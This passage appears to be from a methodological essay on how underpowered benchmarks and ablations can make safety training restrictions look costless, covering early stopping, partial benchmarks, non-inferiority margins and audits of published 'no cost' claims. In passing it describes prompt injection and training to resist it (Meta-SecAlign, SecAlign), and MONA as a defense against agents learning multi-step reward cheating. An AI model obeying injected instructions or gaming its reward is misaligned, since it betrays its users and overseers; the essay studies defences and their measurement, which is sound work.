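This trade-off is poor when the loss is small. Saving 26% of steps allows about 35% more trajectories, which lowers the standard error by 14%. The minimum detectable difference would fall from 3 points to 2.6, but the predictions could introduce an error of about a point that more testing would not remove.

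The error partly cancels in a comparison if it is the same for both agents, but it often isn't. On TerminalBench, early stopping lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.6 points in the OpenHands scaffold and by 1.2 points in Claude Code. A tester comparing the two scaffolds would have mismeasured the difference between them by 3.4 points.

A training restriction that changes how a model reasons could cause the same kind of bias, by making the classifiers less accurate for one agent than for the other. Shi and colleagues found that features of the agent's behaviour, including the length and pacing of its written reasoning, contributed most to the savings. The classifiers also do worse with unfamiliar scaffolds. At the same confidence threshold on TerminalBench, 82% of the success predictions were right when the training data excluded the tested model, but only 69% when it excluded the tested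 scaffold.

Early stopping can hide a loss in an agent's ability to recover from errors. An agent that repeats the same failing command looks likely to fail, so the software may stop it just before it would have recovered. If the restriction makes an agent worse at such late recoveries, stopping runs early removes the unrestricted agent's advantage.

Shi and colleagues recommend the method for routine development but recommend full runs for published scores. A tester who needs the savings could run a random sample of the stopped attempts to the end and use the results to correct each agent's score. With 100 such attempts per agent and the accuracy reported for SWE-bench Verified, each correction would still be uncertain by about 0.8 points.

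### Running part of a benchmark

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, asked how much of a benchmark a tester must run to reach the full benchmark's verdict on two agents. Huang took completed public results, revealed the tasks in many random orders and applied a paired test to each partial set. Each comparison ended with either a winner or no resolution. A partial set counted as sufficient if the rate of wrong verdicts was at most 5%, the tasks covered every required group, and at most 25% of comparisons remained unresolved.

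| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed to identify the higher scorer | Share needed to identify a lead of more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (tasks in everyday apps) | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | more than 95% | 35% |

Testing on only a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks produced few wrong verdicts but left 94% of comparisons unresolved. The error rate alone would have made this partial test look reliable.

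The required share of tasks is high partly because each software project must appear in roughly its usual proportion. On SWE-bench Lite, relaxing this rule by one task per project reduced the share needed to identify the higher-scoring agent to 75%. Drawing more tasks from groups where the agents' results differ most also reduced it to 75%, but a tester would need earlier data to identify those groups.

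The order of tasks also matters. Running tau-bench's cheapest tasks first covered a quarter of the tasks for 11.5% of the cost, but always missed part of the required coverage. When the unproven agent was more than five points better, the partial test failed to detect this in four out of five cases. Cheap tasks are often short, so running them first could also miss a loss that appears only late in long trajectories.

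Huang's shares are probably too low for testing a training restriction, because they come from comparing public leaderboard entries, which usually differ far more than two versions of one model do. Running the full benchmark can also rank two agents in the wrong order when they are a point apart, since repeated runs of a single agent often differ by more than that.

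## How can a small ablation make a costly training restriction look free?

Suppose a training restriction lowers an agent's per-step reliability from 99% to 98.5%. The developer trains one small model with the restriction and one without it, then tests each on 100 independent ten-step tasks. The expected success rates are 90.4% for the unrestricted model and 86.0% for the restricted one, so a typical result would be 90 passes against 86. That gap is less than one standard error, so the developer reports that the restriction had no significant effect.

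The experiment had only about a 16% chance of detecting the loss. In about one in five such experiments, the restricted model would match or beat the unrestricted one. For 80% power, the developer would need about 815 tasks per model.

The loss matters on longer tasks. The restricted agent makes errors that ruin the task 1.5 times as often, so its 50% horizon falls from 69 steps to 46. On 200-step tasks, its success rate falls from 13% to 5%.

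A result of 90% against 86% has a 95% confidence interval that runs from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 13. A 13-point loss would make the restricted agent's per-step error rate 2.5 times as high and its horizon 60% shorter. The data are therefore consistent with a restriction that has no effect, but also with one that severely limits the agent on long tasks.

### Why the test misses the loss

The rows of the next table change one aspect of the experiment at a time, except the last, which adds chance variation in training to the larger test. Per-step reliability on ordinary tasks is 99% and 98.5% throughout.

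| Experiment | Expected success rates | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks of 10 steps per model | 90.4% and 86.0% | 16% |
| The same, but half the tasks are so easy that neither model ever fails them | 95.2% and 93.0% | 10% |
| 100 tasks of 50 steps | 60.5% and 47.0% | 49% |
| 100 tasks of 100 steps | 36.6% and 22.1% | 63% |
| 815 tasks of 10 steps | 90.4% and 86.0% | 80% |
| 815 tasks of 10 steps, with a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs | 90.4% and 86.0% | 55% |

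The basic problem is that the original experiment produces only about 24 failures across both models, while Schoenfeld's formula requires 191 to detect a ratio of 1.5. Using more trajectories or longer ones would produce the additional failures.

Short tasks also make the loss look small. A 50% rise in the error rate lowers success by 4.5 points on ten-step tasks and by 14.5 points on 100-step tasks. A developer who saw the larger gap would probably not call the restriction harmless, even before testing it for significance. If the harm begins only after step 100, ten-step tasks cannot reveal it.

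High scores can hide a loss even when the tasks are not short, because tasks that any recent model passes shrink the difference between the scores. If such tasks make up half the test in the example, the expected difference falls to 2.2 points, and the developer needs about 1,740 tasks per model instead of 815.

Luck in training hardly matters in the original experiment, because the noise from 100 tasks is much larger. It becomes important once the developer has fixed the other problems, as the last row shows. Developers often know this but lack the resources for more training runs. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that adding more seeds was impractical because of the time and computing required. Midtraining is a stage between a model's general pretraining and its final training, and some developers use it to instil safe behaviour.

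### Reading "not significant" as "no effect"

None of these weaknesses would mislead anyone if the developer reported the confidence interval. The false conclusion comes from treating a nonsignificant difference as zero. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes the same mistake in medicine, where researchers called trials "negative" if they found no significant difference between treatments. The label implies that the trial showed the treatments were equal, when usually it only failed to show that they differ.

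Their main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the treatments differed by the amount they considered worthwhile, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

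Such trials were common. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials from 1978 and 1979 that had found no significant difference. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness. Nine years after their first note, they gave another example in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004). A paper had concluded that removing children's adenoids does not prevent ear infections, but its confidence interval was compatible with a reduction in risk of 18 percentage points.

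Repeating an underpowered experiment does not help if people count significant results instead of pooling the data. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five showed a significant benefit. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. According to Altman and Bland, the nonsignificant results had delayed recognition of the drugs' value for a long time.

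The same could happen with a training restriction. Suppose eight teams each run the 100-task ablation on their own pair of models. The most likely outcome is that one team finds a significant loss and seven do not, and there is a 24% chance that none does. A reader who only counted the significant results would conclude that the restriction is probably harmless. But pooling the eight experiments would give close to 80% power, because together they contain almost as many tasks as the developer needed.

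Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they question whether a lack of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at risk. An ablation of a training restriction resembles the second case because its purpose is to detect harm. It is a mistake to treat a nonsignificant result as reassurance, as Virginia's highway department did with right turns at red lights.

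### How much could published "no cost" claims have missed?

Several papers since 2025 report that a safety-motivated training method reduces capability little or not at all. Their published sample sizes let us calculate the smallest loss each test would detect with 80% power. A large value means that the test could not have ruled out a loss, but it isn't evidence that one occurred.

A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page, email or file, hoping an agent will obey it. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore such instructions. They report no noticeable drop in usefulness. For their main model, Llama-3.3-70B, the largest fall on any of eight benchmarks was 2.7 percentage points.

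That fall came from WASP, a test of web navigation with 37 ordinary tasks. The original model completed 23 of them (62.2%) and the trained model completed 22 (59.5%), a difference of one task. The published 95% intervals are 45% to 78% for the original model and 42% to 75% for the trained one. If we treat the two sets of attempts as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a gain of about 20 points to a loss of about 25. Under the formula p^n, a 25-point loss would mean roughly twice as many errors per step.

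The paper also used AgentDojo, in which agents complete office and household tasks by calling software tools, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The last column of this table again treats the two models' attempts as independent.

| Test and model | Tasks | Passed before training | Passed after | Detectable loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, Llama-3.3-70B | 37 | 23 | 22 | 31 |
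| AgentDojo, Llama-3.3-70B | 97 | 58 | 82 | 20 |
| AgentDojo, Llama-4-Scout | 97 | 55 | 53 | 20 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-4B | 97 | 42 | 41 | 19 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-27B | 97 | 87 | 85 | 15 |
| GPQA Diamond, Llama-3.3-70B | 198 | 99 | 95 | 14 |

Both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired analysis would be more sensitive. If pairing halves the variance, as Wang found it usually does, each figure in the last column falls by about 30%. The WASP test would still miss losses smaller than about 22 points.

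Llama-3.3-70B's large improvement on AgentDojo is unlikely to be due to chance. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found in the logs that the trained model had stopped making two kinds of mistake: failing to issue a usable tool call and repeating calls in a loop. They do not know why, and the other models did not improve. A gain like this makes a small loss elsewhere harder to see, because the total score combines the two.

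The attempts on these tests were also fairly short. Everything the agent read and wrote had to fit within 16,000 tokens on AgentDojo and 24,000 on WASP, so neither test could show what happens in much longer attempts.

An older method, SecAlign, had been reported to cause a "negligible" loss, but that claim did not hold up in the same paper. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B, the model's score on MMLU's exam questions fell only from 86.3% to 85.8%, but its passes on AgentDojo fell from 58 to six.

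SecAlign's training examples always placed the attacker's instruction at the end of the text, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's own request. When a user asked a model trained with the same attack placement to read a file and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty response. MMLU had over 14,000 questions, enough to detect a loss of about 1.2 points between the two models, but adding more questions would not have revealed this problem.

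*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that invented training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and flattery. According to the abstract, the methods worked "while largely preserving general capability".

The capability check used 300 MMLU questions, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a response follows precise instructions. Each item needs only one response. A method failed the check only if the trained model's 95% interval lay entirely below the original model's interval on at least one of the three tests.

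That rule is more lenient than an ordinary significance test. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the scores differ by 2.77 standard errors of the difference, whereas a difference becomes significant at 1.96. With 200 items and baseline scores between 60% and 80%, the true loss must be roughly 16 to 18 points for the rule to reject a method four times in five.

MMLU scores were unchanged or higher for eight of the ten reported methods, and GSM8K scores were unchanged or higher for seven. The largest fall on GSM8K was 10 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and every method passed. A 12-point drop on 200 prompts would be significant in an ordinary unpaired test, because the standard error of the difference cannot exceed 5 points. However, ten methods on three benchmarks make 30 comparisons, so one or two would probably be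 significant by chance.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this in their appendix, but not in their abstract. They write that the loss is in instruction-following, that their check flags a drop only if it exceeds roughly 11 to 13 points, and that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot certify that capability is unchanged. They also warn that the methods may harm abilities they did not measure.

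In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to a 6.9-billion-parameter model's pretraining data. The documents made up about 1% of the data. They reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions about scenarios like those in the documents. The paper reports an average drop of at most four percentage points across seven common capability benchmarks, which it calls a "minimal safety tax".

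Unlike a claim of no loss, this one comes with a measurement, so readers can judge whether four points is minimal. On the ten-step tasks in the worked example, a loss of about that size meant 50% more errors per step and a horizon a third shorter. That conversion does not apply to general benchmarks, because their questions are not sequences of agent steps. But a four-point loss on short questions does not show that the loss on long tasks would be small.

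Random variation between training runs limits how precisely an experiment like this can measure how much a restriction lowers scores. With one model per recipe, the earlier floor of about 4 points applies to each benchmark, however many questions it has. If this variation were independent across the seven benchmarks, the floor for their average would be about 1.5 points. Both figures assume pretraining runs vary about as much as the later training stages researchers have measured. Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours, or $50,000 at the rental price used earlier, so training seven models for each of the two recipes would cost about $700,000.

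*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that its method, PreSafe, makes models safer while "effectively preserving reasoning capability". It tested two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on three benchmarks, generating one solution per problem. At a baseline accuracy of 50%, the smallest detectable loss is about 32 percentage points on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024 and 14 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. At a baseline of 90%, it is about 6 points on the 500 problems of MATH-500.

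*Safety Tax* (2025) used the same benchmarks, AIME, GPQA and MATH-500, and found that two kinds of safety training significantly lowered reasoning scores. The kind that made the model safer also lowered them more. The paper concludes that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when a model is trained for one after the other. The PreSafe experiments contradict that conclusion only if the true loss in reasoning from their method is small, and a 30-problem test provides little evidence about whether it is.

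### A prompt change that passed weeks of tests

A developer can also miss a loss after extensive testing. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained why users had complained for weeks that the company's coding agent was getting worse. Anthropic found three separate causes, including a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each session.

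The company's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so engineers added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. They tested the change for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations they ran, and therefore released it with the model on 16 April.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

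This was a change to a prompt, so it doesn't show how much training restrictions reduce performance. It does show how a developer with skilled staff and plenty of computing power can miss a loss. Anthropic does not report how many tasks either set of evaluations contained. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* attributes the miss to the narrowness of the original set. That explanation fits Anthropic's account, since the drop appeared on one evaluation in a wider set.

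The test may also have been too small. If 3% means three percentage points and the agent passes 60% of the tasks, an unpaired comparison needs about 4,200 tasks per version to detect the drop, and a paired one needs about half as many. A test with a few hundred tasks would probably have missed the drop even if it had covered the right kind of work.

Another of the three causes was purely a problem of test coverage. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, so more tests on fresh sessions would not have revealed it.

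Anthropic also could not quickly confirm the decline from real use. It began looking into user reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the overall decline looked inconsistent.

### What small ablations are good for

An experiment with 100 ten-step tasks per model is still worth running. It costs about $370 at the leaderboard's average price per trajectory, and probably less with tasks this short. The table shows how often the experiment detects losses of different sizes when the unrestricted agent is 99% reliable per step.

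| Restricted agent's per-step reliability | 50% horizon (steps) | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 46 | 16% |
| 98% | 34 | 44% |
| 97% | 23 | 88% |
| 96% | 17 | 99% |

A developer with a dozen possible restrictions can use such tests to discard the worst within days, then run larger comparisons only on the rest. SecAlign's failure on AgentDojo was so severe that, by the two-proportion formula, about ten tasks would have been enough to detect it. Earlier researchers could have found a loss of that size with a handful of tool-calling tasks. For finding such large losses, a few tasks of several kinds are more useful than many of one kind.

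Small experiments can also make a harmless restriction look as if it reduces reliability. If the restricted and unrestricted agents both have a per-step reliability of 99%, the restricted one will score at least five points lower on 100 ten-step tasks about 14% of the time. Most of these gaps are not statistically significant, but a developer who looks only at the two scores may abandon a useful safety measure because of one. The risk grows if the developer tests ten harmless restrictions against the same unrestricted model, because one lucky run by that model can make all ten look harmful.

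Running many evaluations also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent evaluations at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a significant difference between two equally good agents, and about a 40% chance that at least one shows a significant drop. In Anthropic's case, the same evaluation showed a drop for two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Acting at once also took little effort, since the engineers only had to delete a line. A developer who has built a restriction into months of training has more reason to repeat the test before acting.

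Low power also exaggerates the losses that researchers find. In the worked example, the true loss is 4.5 points, but a measured gap has to reach about nine points to count as significant. A developer who gets a significant result will therefore think that the restriction at least doubles the error rate, when it actually raises the rate by half.

Researchers can misread a small benchmark in both directions within one paper. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues describe their method's WASP score of 59.5% as noticeably different from SecAlign's 45.9%. The gap is five tasks out of 37, about 1.2 standard errors in an unpaired test. The AgentDojo results support their case against SecAlign far better.

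Too little training can also make a restriction seem to hurt performance. MONA trains an agent to consider only the immediate result of each action, with an overseer's approval in place of long-term reward, so that the agent does not learn multi-step ways to cheat for reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested versions in which a trained model supplies the approval. Its runs lasted 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most used a single seed.

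The paper warns that longer training might restore the agents' capability or bring the cheating back. It also notes that the absence of cheating may partly reflect poor training, since an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. An experiment this small can therefore overstate both how much a restriction reduces capability and how much it reduces cheating.

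## What would show that a training restriction costs almost nothing?

A developer who claims that a restriction causes almost no loss of reliability has to state the largest loss that would count as "almost none", and then rule out anything larger. A *non-inferiority test* does this by assuming that the restricted agent is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise, whereas an ordinary significance test assumes that the two agents are equal. With a non-inferiority test, running too few tasks makes it harder, not easier, to claim that the loss is small.

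### Testing against a margin

The *non-inferiority margin* is the largest acceptable loss, which the tester fixes before the test. The starting hypothesis is that the true loss is at least as large as the margin. The tester rejects this hypothesis, and concludes that the loss is smaller than the margin, if the measured loss is more than 1.645 standard errors below the margin. If the true loss is at least as large as the margin, the tester reaches this conclusion at most 5% of the time.

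The tester can get the same answer from a 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the measured loss. The restricted agent passes if the upper end of the interval is below the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because there is a 5% risk of error at each end.

An *equivalence test* also checks that the restricted agent isn't better by more than the margin. It consists of two one-sided tests, one in each direction, and it succeeds only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between a loss equal to the margin and a gain equal to the margin. Non-inferiority is usually enough for a training restriction, because an improvement in the model isn't a reason to reject the restriction.

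With a margin of five percentage points, the interval leads to one of four verdicts:

| 90% interval for the loss (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −2 to 3 | Acceptable: any loss is smaller than the margin |
| 6 to 12 | Unacceptable: the loss is larger than the margin |
| 2.2 to 7.8 | Harmful to some degree, but the loss may be on either side of the margin |
| −3.5 to 11.5 | Inconclusive: the data fit both no loss and an unacceptable one |

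An interval from 1 to 4 would also be acceptable because the loss, though statistically significant, would be smaller than the developer had agreed to tolerate. The third row is the earlier paired comparison of two agents that scored 62% and 57% on the same 500 tasks. The last row is the underpowered ablation in which 90 and 86 of 100 attempts passed. Its developer reported no significant effect, but the correct verdict was "inconclusive".

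*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a robot-control paper, uses a similar rule. It calls two methods equivalent if the interval for their difference lies entirely within three points of zero, different if it lies entirely outside that range, and the test inconclusive otherwise. It applies the same three-point margin to success on chains of five tasks, which is stricter than applying it to single tasks. A robot that completes each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes 59% of the chains, so a three-point drop on the chains corresponds to a drop of only 0.9 points on each task.

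### A margin for long tasks

By the same arithmetic, a small margin on short tasks can allow a large loss on long ones. Suppose the unrestricted agent has a per-step reliability of 99%, which gives it a 90.4% success rate on ten-step tasks. If a developer accepts a loss of five percentage points on those tasks, the restricted agent may score as low as 85.4%. At that score, it makes 57% more ruinous errors per step. Its 50% horizon is 44 steps instead of 69, and it passes 21% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

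How much a five-point margin permits depends on how often the unrestricted agent passes:

| Unrestricted agent passes | Error ratio at a 5-point loss | Loss of horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 3.6 | 72% |
| 90% | 1.54 | 35% |
| 70% | 1.21 | 17% |
| 50% | 1.15 | 13% |

A developer can avoid the problem by setting the margin on the horizon itself. Under the formula p^n, a tolerated horizon loss of 20% is an error ratio of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, whatever the length of the tasks. The number of errors that the test has to observe follows from the same derivation as Schoenfeld's formula, with 1.645 in place of 1.96:

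total errors needed = 4 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (ln ratio)² = 24.7 / (ln ratio)²

This gives an 80% chance of passing a restriction that causes no loss. The last two columns assume 50-step tasks, 99% per-step reliability and a price of $1.84 per trajectory, the average in the large agent leaderboard described earlier.

| Tolerated horizon loss | Error ratio | Total errors needed | Trajectories per agent | Cost of both agents |
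|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 2,230 | 2,820 | $10,400 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 500 | 630 | $2,300 |
| 50% | 2 | 51 | 65 | $240 |

If the restriction does cause a small loss, the test needs more errors to show that the loss is within the margin. With a margin of 1.25 and a true ratio of 1.1, it needs about 1,500 errors, compared with 500 if there were no loss. This number grows without limit as the true ratio approaches the margin.

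Random variation between training runs increases these figures when the claim is about the restriction rather than two particular models. On 50-step tasks, a 20% horizon loss lowers the success rate by about seven points. With one model per recipe and a known standard deviation of 1 point between training runs, the test needs about a third more trajectories. A 10% horizon loss lowers the success rate by only 3.3 points, so with one model per recipe and the same variation between runs, no number of trajectories is enough.

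The test tasks also have to be as long as the tasks the claim covers, because a test can't detect a loss that begins after its last step, even if the margin is set on the horizon.

A developer has to choose how much horizon it is willing to lose, because statistics cannot determine the right amount. One way is to convert the loss into delay. If a developer's horizon doubles every six months, a 10% loss sets it back about four weeks, a 20% loss about two months and a 50% loss six months. The developer can weigh that delay against what the restriction is supposed to prevent. Several restrictions need a limit on their combined loss, because five that each cut the horizon by 10% would together cut it by 41% if their effects multiply.

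Some researchers instead base the margin on the noise in their own experiment. In *ETA*, Mitra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to save time by ending an agent's reasoning once its next action seems settled. They scored 692 individual actions across 155 customer-service tasks, because no version of the agent completed more than 30 of the tasks. Versions that should have performed equally differed by up to 3.18 points, so they used that as the margin. The faster agent scored 2.02 points higher than its main competitor, and the lower end of the interval was a loss of 2.22 points. It passed because that loss was smaller than the margin.

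Mitra and colleagues conclude that any loss is smaller than their experiment can resolve. That is accurate, but it doesn't mean that users could tolerate a loss of that size. Under the same rule, a noisier experiment would have had a wider margin. *Operon-S1* (2026), which tests a controller for biomedical agents, also bases its margin on how much the baseline varies between runs, though it gives no verdict where there is only one baseline run. It is better to base the margin on the loss users can tolerate, and then choose the number of runs based on the noise.

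A tester who never set a margin can still work out the smallest margin the data would have satisfied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such figures but calls them "exclusion bounds", because they rule out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are harmless. It adds that these smaller effects could build up over repeated rounds of the process it studied.

### An audit of "negligible" losses

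The closest audit of such claims concerns *compression*, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Developers often describe the resulting loss as negligible. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 17 of these claims from research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. One did not meet the audit's criteria. None of the other 16 had a numerical margin set in advance or publicly released item-by-item results, which an outsider would need to check the claim.

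Singh could not judge the sample size for five of the 16 claims, because too little was reported or the score was the wrong kind. Ten of the other 11 were tested on enough items for a margin of two points. The exception was the claim for GPTQ, a well-known compression method, which was tested on 1,838 items when an estimated 2,010 were needed. Those 1,838 items would have been enough if the estimate of how often the two models disagree had been slightly lower. The audit therefore found missing margins and missing data much more often than inadequate sample sizes, and Singh does not call any claim false. Sixteen claims are too few to estimate how common these omissions are.

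Across versions of the audit, Singh's count of undersized evaluations rose from one to five, fell to four, then returned to one. The middle versions used each source's largest reported difference as if it were a margin. The data did not change much, so most of the change in the count came from the choice of margin.

The sample sizes come from a formula for two models that answer the same items:

items needed = 6.18 × (share of items on which the models disagree) / margin²

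The constant is again (1.645 + 0.842)². Singh analysed 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals to find typical disagreement rates. The table assumes a margin of two points and no true difference.

| Benchmark | Typical disagreement | Items needed, paired | Items needed, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 7,727 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 2,671 |
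| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | 7,233 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 7,722 |

Halving the margin to one point quadruples the number of items each benchmark needs. A benchmark with harder questions does not necessarily need more items, since GPQA needs about a third as many as MMLU.

Testing agents that act partly at random takes more tasks. In the KTH experiment on SWE-bench Verified, two runs of the same agent disagreed on about 12% to 22% of the bugs. Showing that two such agents are within two percentage points of each other would take between 1,850 and 3,400 tasks attempted once each, even if the agents were identical. The benchmark has only 500 tasks, so the tester would have to repeat each one several times, and the result would then apply only to those tasks.

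An average score can also stay the same while many of the model's answers change. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems. Moving from one version to the other turned 9.1% of answers from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Across the published comparisons, the typical disagreement was about five times the typical difference in average score. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models still got different items right.

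For agents, much of this disagreement is due to chance. It becomes a problem when the gains and losses fall on different kinds of task. If a restriction raised the success rate by five percentage points on short tasks and lowered it by five on long ones, the average score on a benchmark with equal numbers of each would not change. A developer who wants to claim that long tasks are unaffected has to apply the margin to them separately.

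### An equivalence test with eight training runs

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, ran the kind of test that the compression claims lacked. An *alignment tax* is the capability a model loses when its developer trains it to behave as intended. Yuan used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. In most pairs, the better answer was a detailed analysis of a company's financial filing and the worse one was a shortened version without its figures. In the rest, the worse answer named the wrong software tool. Yuan tested ordinary preference training, but the same design would work for a safety restriction.

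Yuan trained the four-billion-parameter model eight times with different seeds. Each trained model attempted 160 items on each of three tasks. In *extraction*, it had to pull a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date out of a text. In *JSON*, it had to write a tool call in a fixed format, and in *routing*, assign a request to one of five categories. Yuan compared the scores with those of the same model before preference training.

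The margin was five points in either direction. For a task to count as equivalent, the 90% intervals calculated from the variation between seeds and from the variation between items both had to lie within that margin. At least seven of the eight models also had to be within five points of the original.

| | Extraction | JSON | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 97.5% | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Average score after | 97.0% | 95.2% | 63.6% |
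| Change (points) | −0.5 | −3.5 | −30.2 |
| 90% interval from seeds | −2.1 to 1.0 | −4.6 to −2.5 | −35.7 to −24.7 |
| 90% interval from items | −1.8 to 0.9 | −5.3 to −2.0 | −34.9 to −25.5 |
| Models within 5 points | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Verdict | Equivalent | Equivalence not shown | Not equivalent |

The JSON result belongs in the third row of the earlier table of verdicts, because there is a loss but it may or may not exceed the margin. It failed only because the losses clustered on a few items, which widened the second interval to just past five points. A tester who looked only at the variation between seeds would have declared equivalence. The third condition was also close, because one of the seven models counted as within the margin had lost exactly five points.

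The results include every seed, but seeds 0 and 1 repeated pilot runs whose results Yuan had seen before fixing the plan, so only six outcomes were new. All three verdicts are the same using only those six. The plan's dates come from Yuan's own computer, and no outside party recorded them before the repository became public in October 2026.

Results varied by seed, so a single training run could have been misleading. On extraction, one model gained 2.5 points and another lost 3.8. On routing, final scores ranged from 49% to 77%.

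The margin is the weakest part of the design, and Yuan acknowledges that it was a matter of judgement. The original model got only 1.25% of the JSON items wrong, so a five-point loss would mean five times as many errors. The measured loss of 3.5 points means almost four times as many. If an agent needed ten such tool calls in a row and one wrong call ruined the task, its success rate would fall from 88% to 61%. Even the extraction result, which passed easily, is compatible with an error rate 1.8 times the original. The test gives good evidence about single responses but is a poor basis for claiming that long tasks are safe.

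The scoring rule also affected the results. Partway through training, average extraction accuracy appeared to fall to 62% because the models had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". With a scorer that accepted both forms, accuracy was 99%. Singh found a similar problem on GSM8K, where changing how the software extracted answers raised one model's score from 23% to 57% on the same outputs. A restriction that affects a model's style could therefore appear to reduce accuracy, or to have no effect on it, because of the grader.

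### Checking the test itself

A tester can find faults in the comparison procedure before trusting its results by running the whole procedure on cases where the right answer is known. It should show no difference when a model is compared with itself, and it should detect the damage when the model is compared with a deliberately damaged copy.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) includes both checks in a study of ways to run models more cheaply. Another language model rated each response on a seven-point scale, and Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 points in advance. When the same unmodified model answered 220 prompts twice, the two sets of responses differed by 0.05 points on average, with a 95% interval that included zero.

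A second check used a faster way of generating text that, in theory, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so any difference would point to a software fault. This check revealed two such faults during development. In a second model, it also showed a small but significant drop of 0.14 points, which Kaplan could not explain.

For the damaged copies, Kaplan used two shortcuts that skip part of the model's computation and had caused losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier work. The new test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but it measured them at 1.07 and 1.67 points, which was larger than expected. Among the other methods, storing weights in four bits passed the equivalence test, but storing them in three bits failed. The three-bit version lost only 0.09 points on simple arithmetic but 1.11 points on multi-step problems. The unmodified model had a perfect rating on every arithmetic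 prompt, so those prompts were unlikely to reveal a small loss.

For an agent, the tester can plant a loss exactly as large as the margin. If the unrestricted agent has a per-step error rate of 1% and the margin is a ratio of 1.25, the software should add an error that makes the task fail at one step in 400, for example by silently undoing an edit. On 50-step tasks, this lowers the success rate from 60.5% to 53.4%. The damaged agent should then pass the test no more than 5% of the time. Planting errors only after step 100 would show whether the test can detect a loss that begins late.

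Repeating a full comparison often enough to measure that 5% would take a lot of computing time. A faster method takes recorded results and marks each successful attempt of n steps as a failure with probability 1 − 0.9975^n. A computer can repeat this thousands of times from one set of trajectories. The simulation checks the statistics but not the grader or the test environment, so the tester should also run some attempts with real planted errors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise simulated its main tests with no effect and with a planted one before using any computing time on models.

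A planted change can also show that a test fails to detect some changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured whether further training makes a model more self-interested. In the self-comparisons, two of the 95% intervals across 40 model set-ups excluded zero, the number expected by chance.

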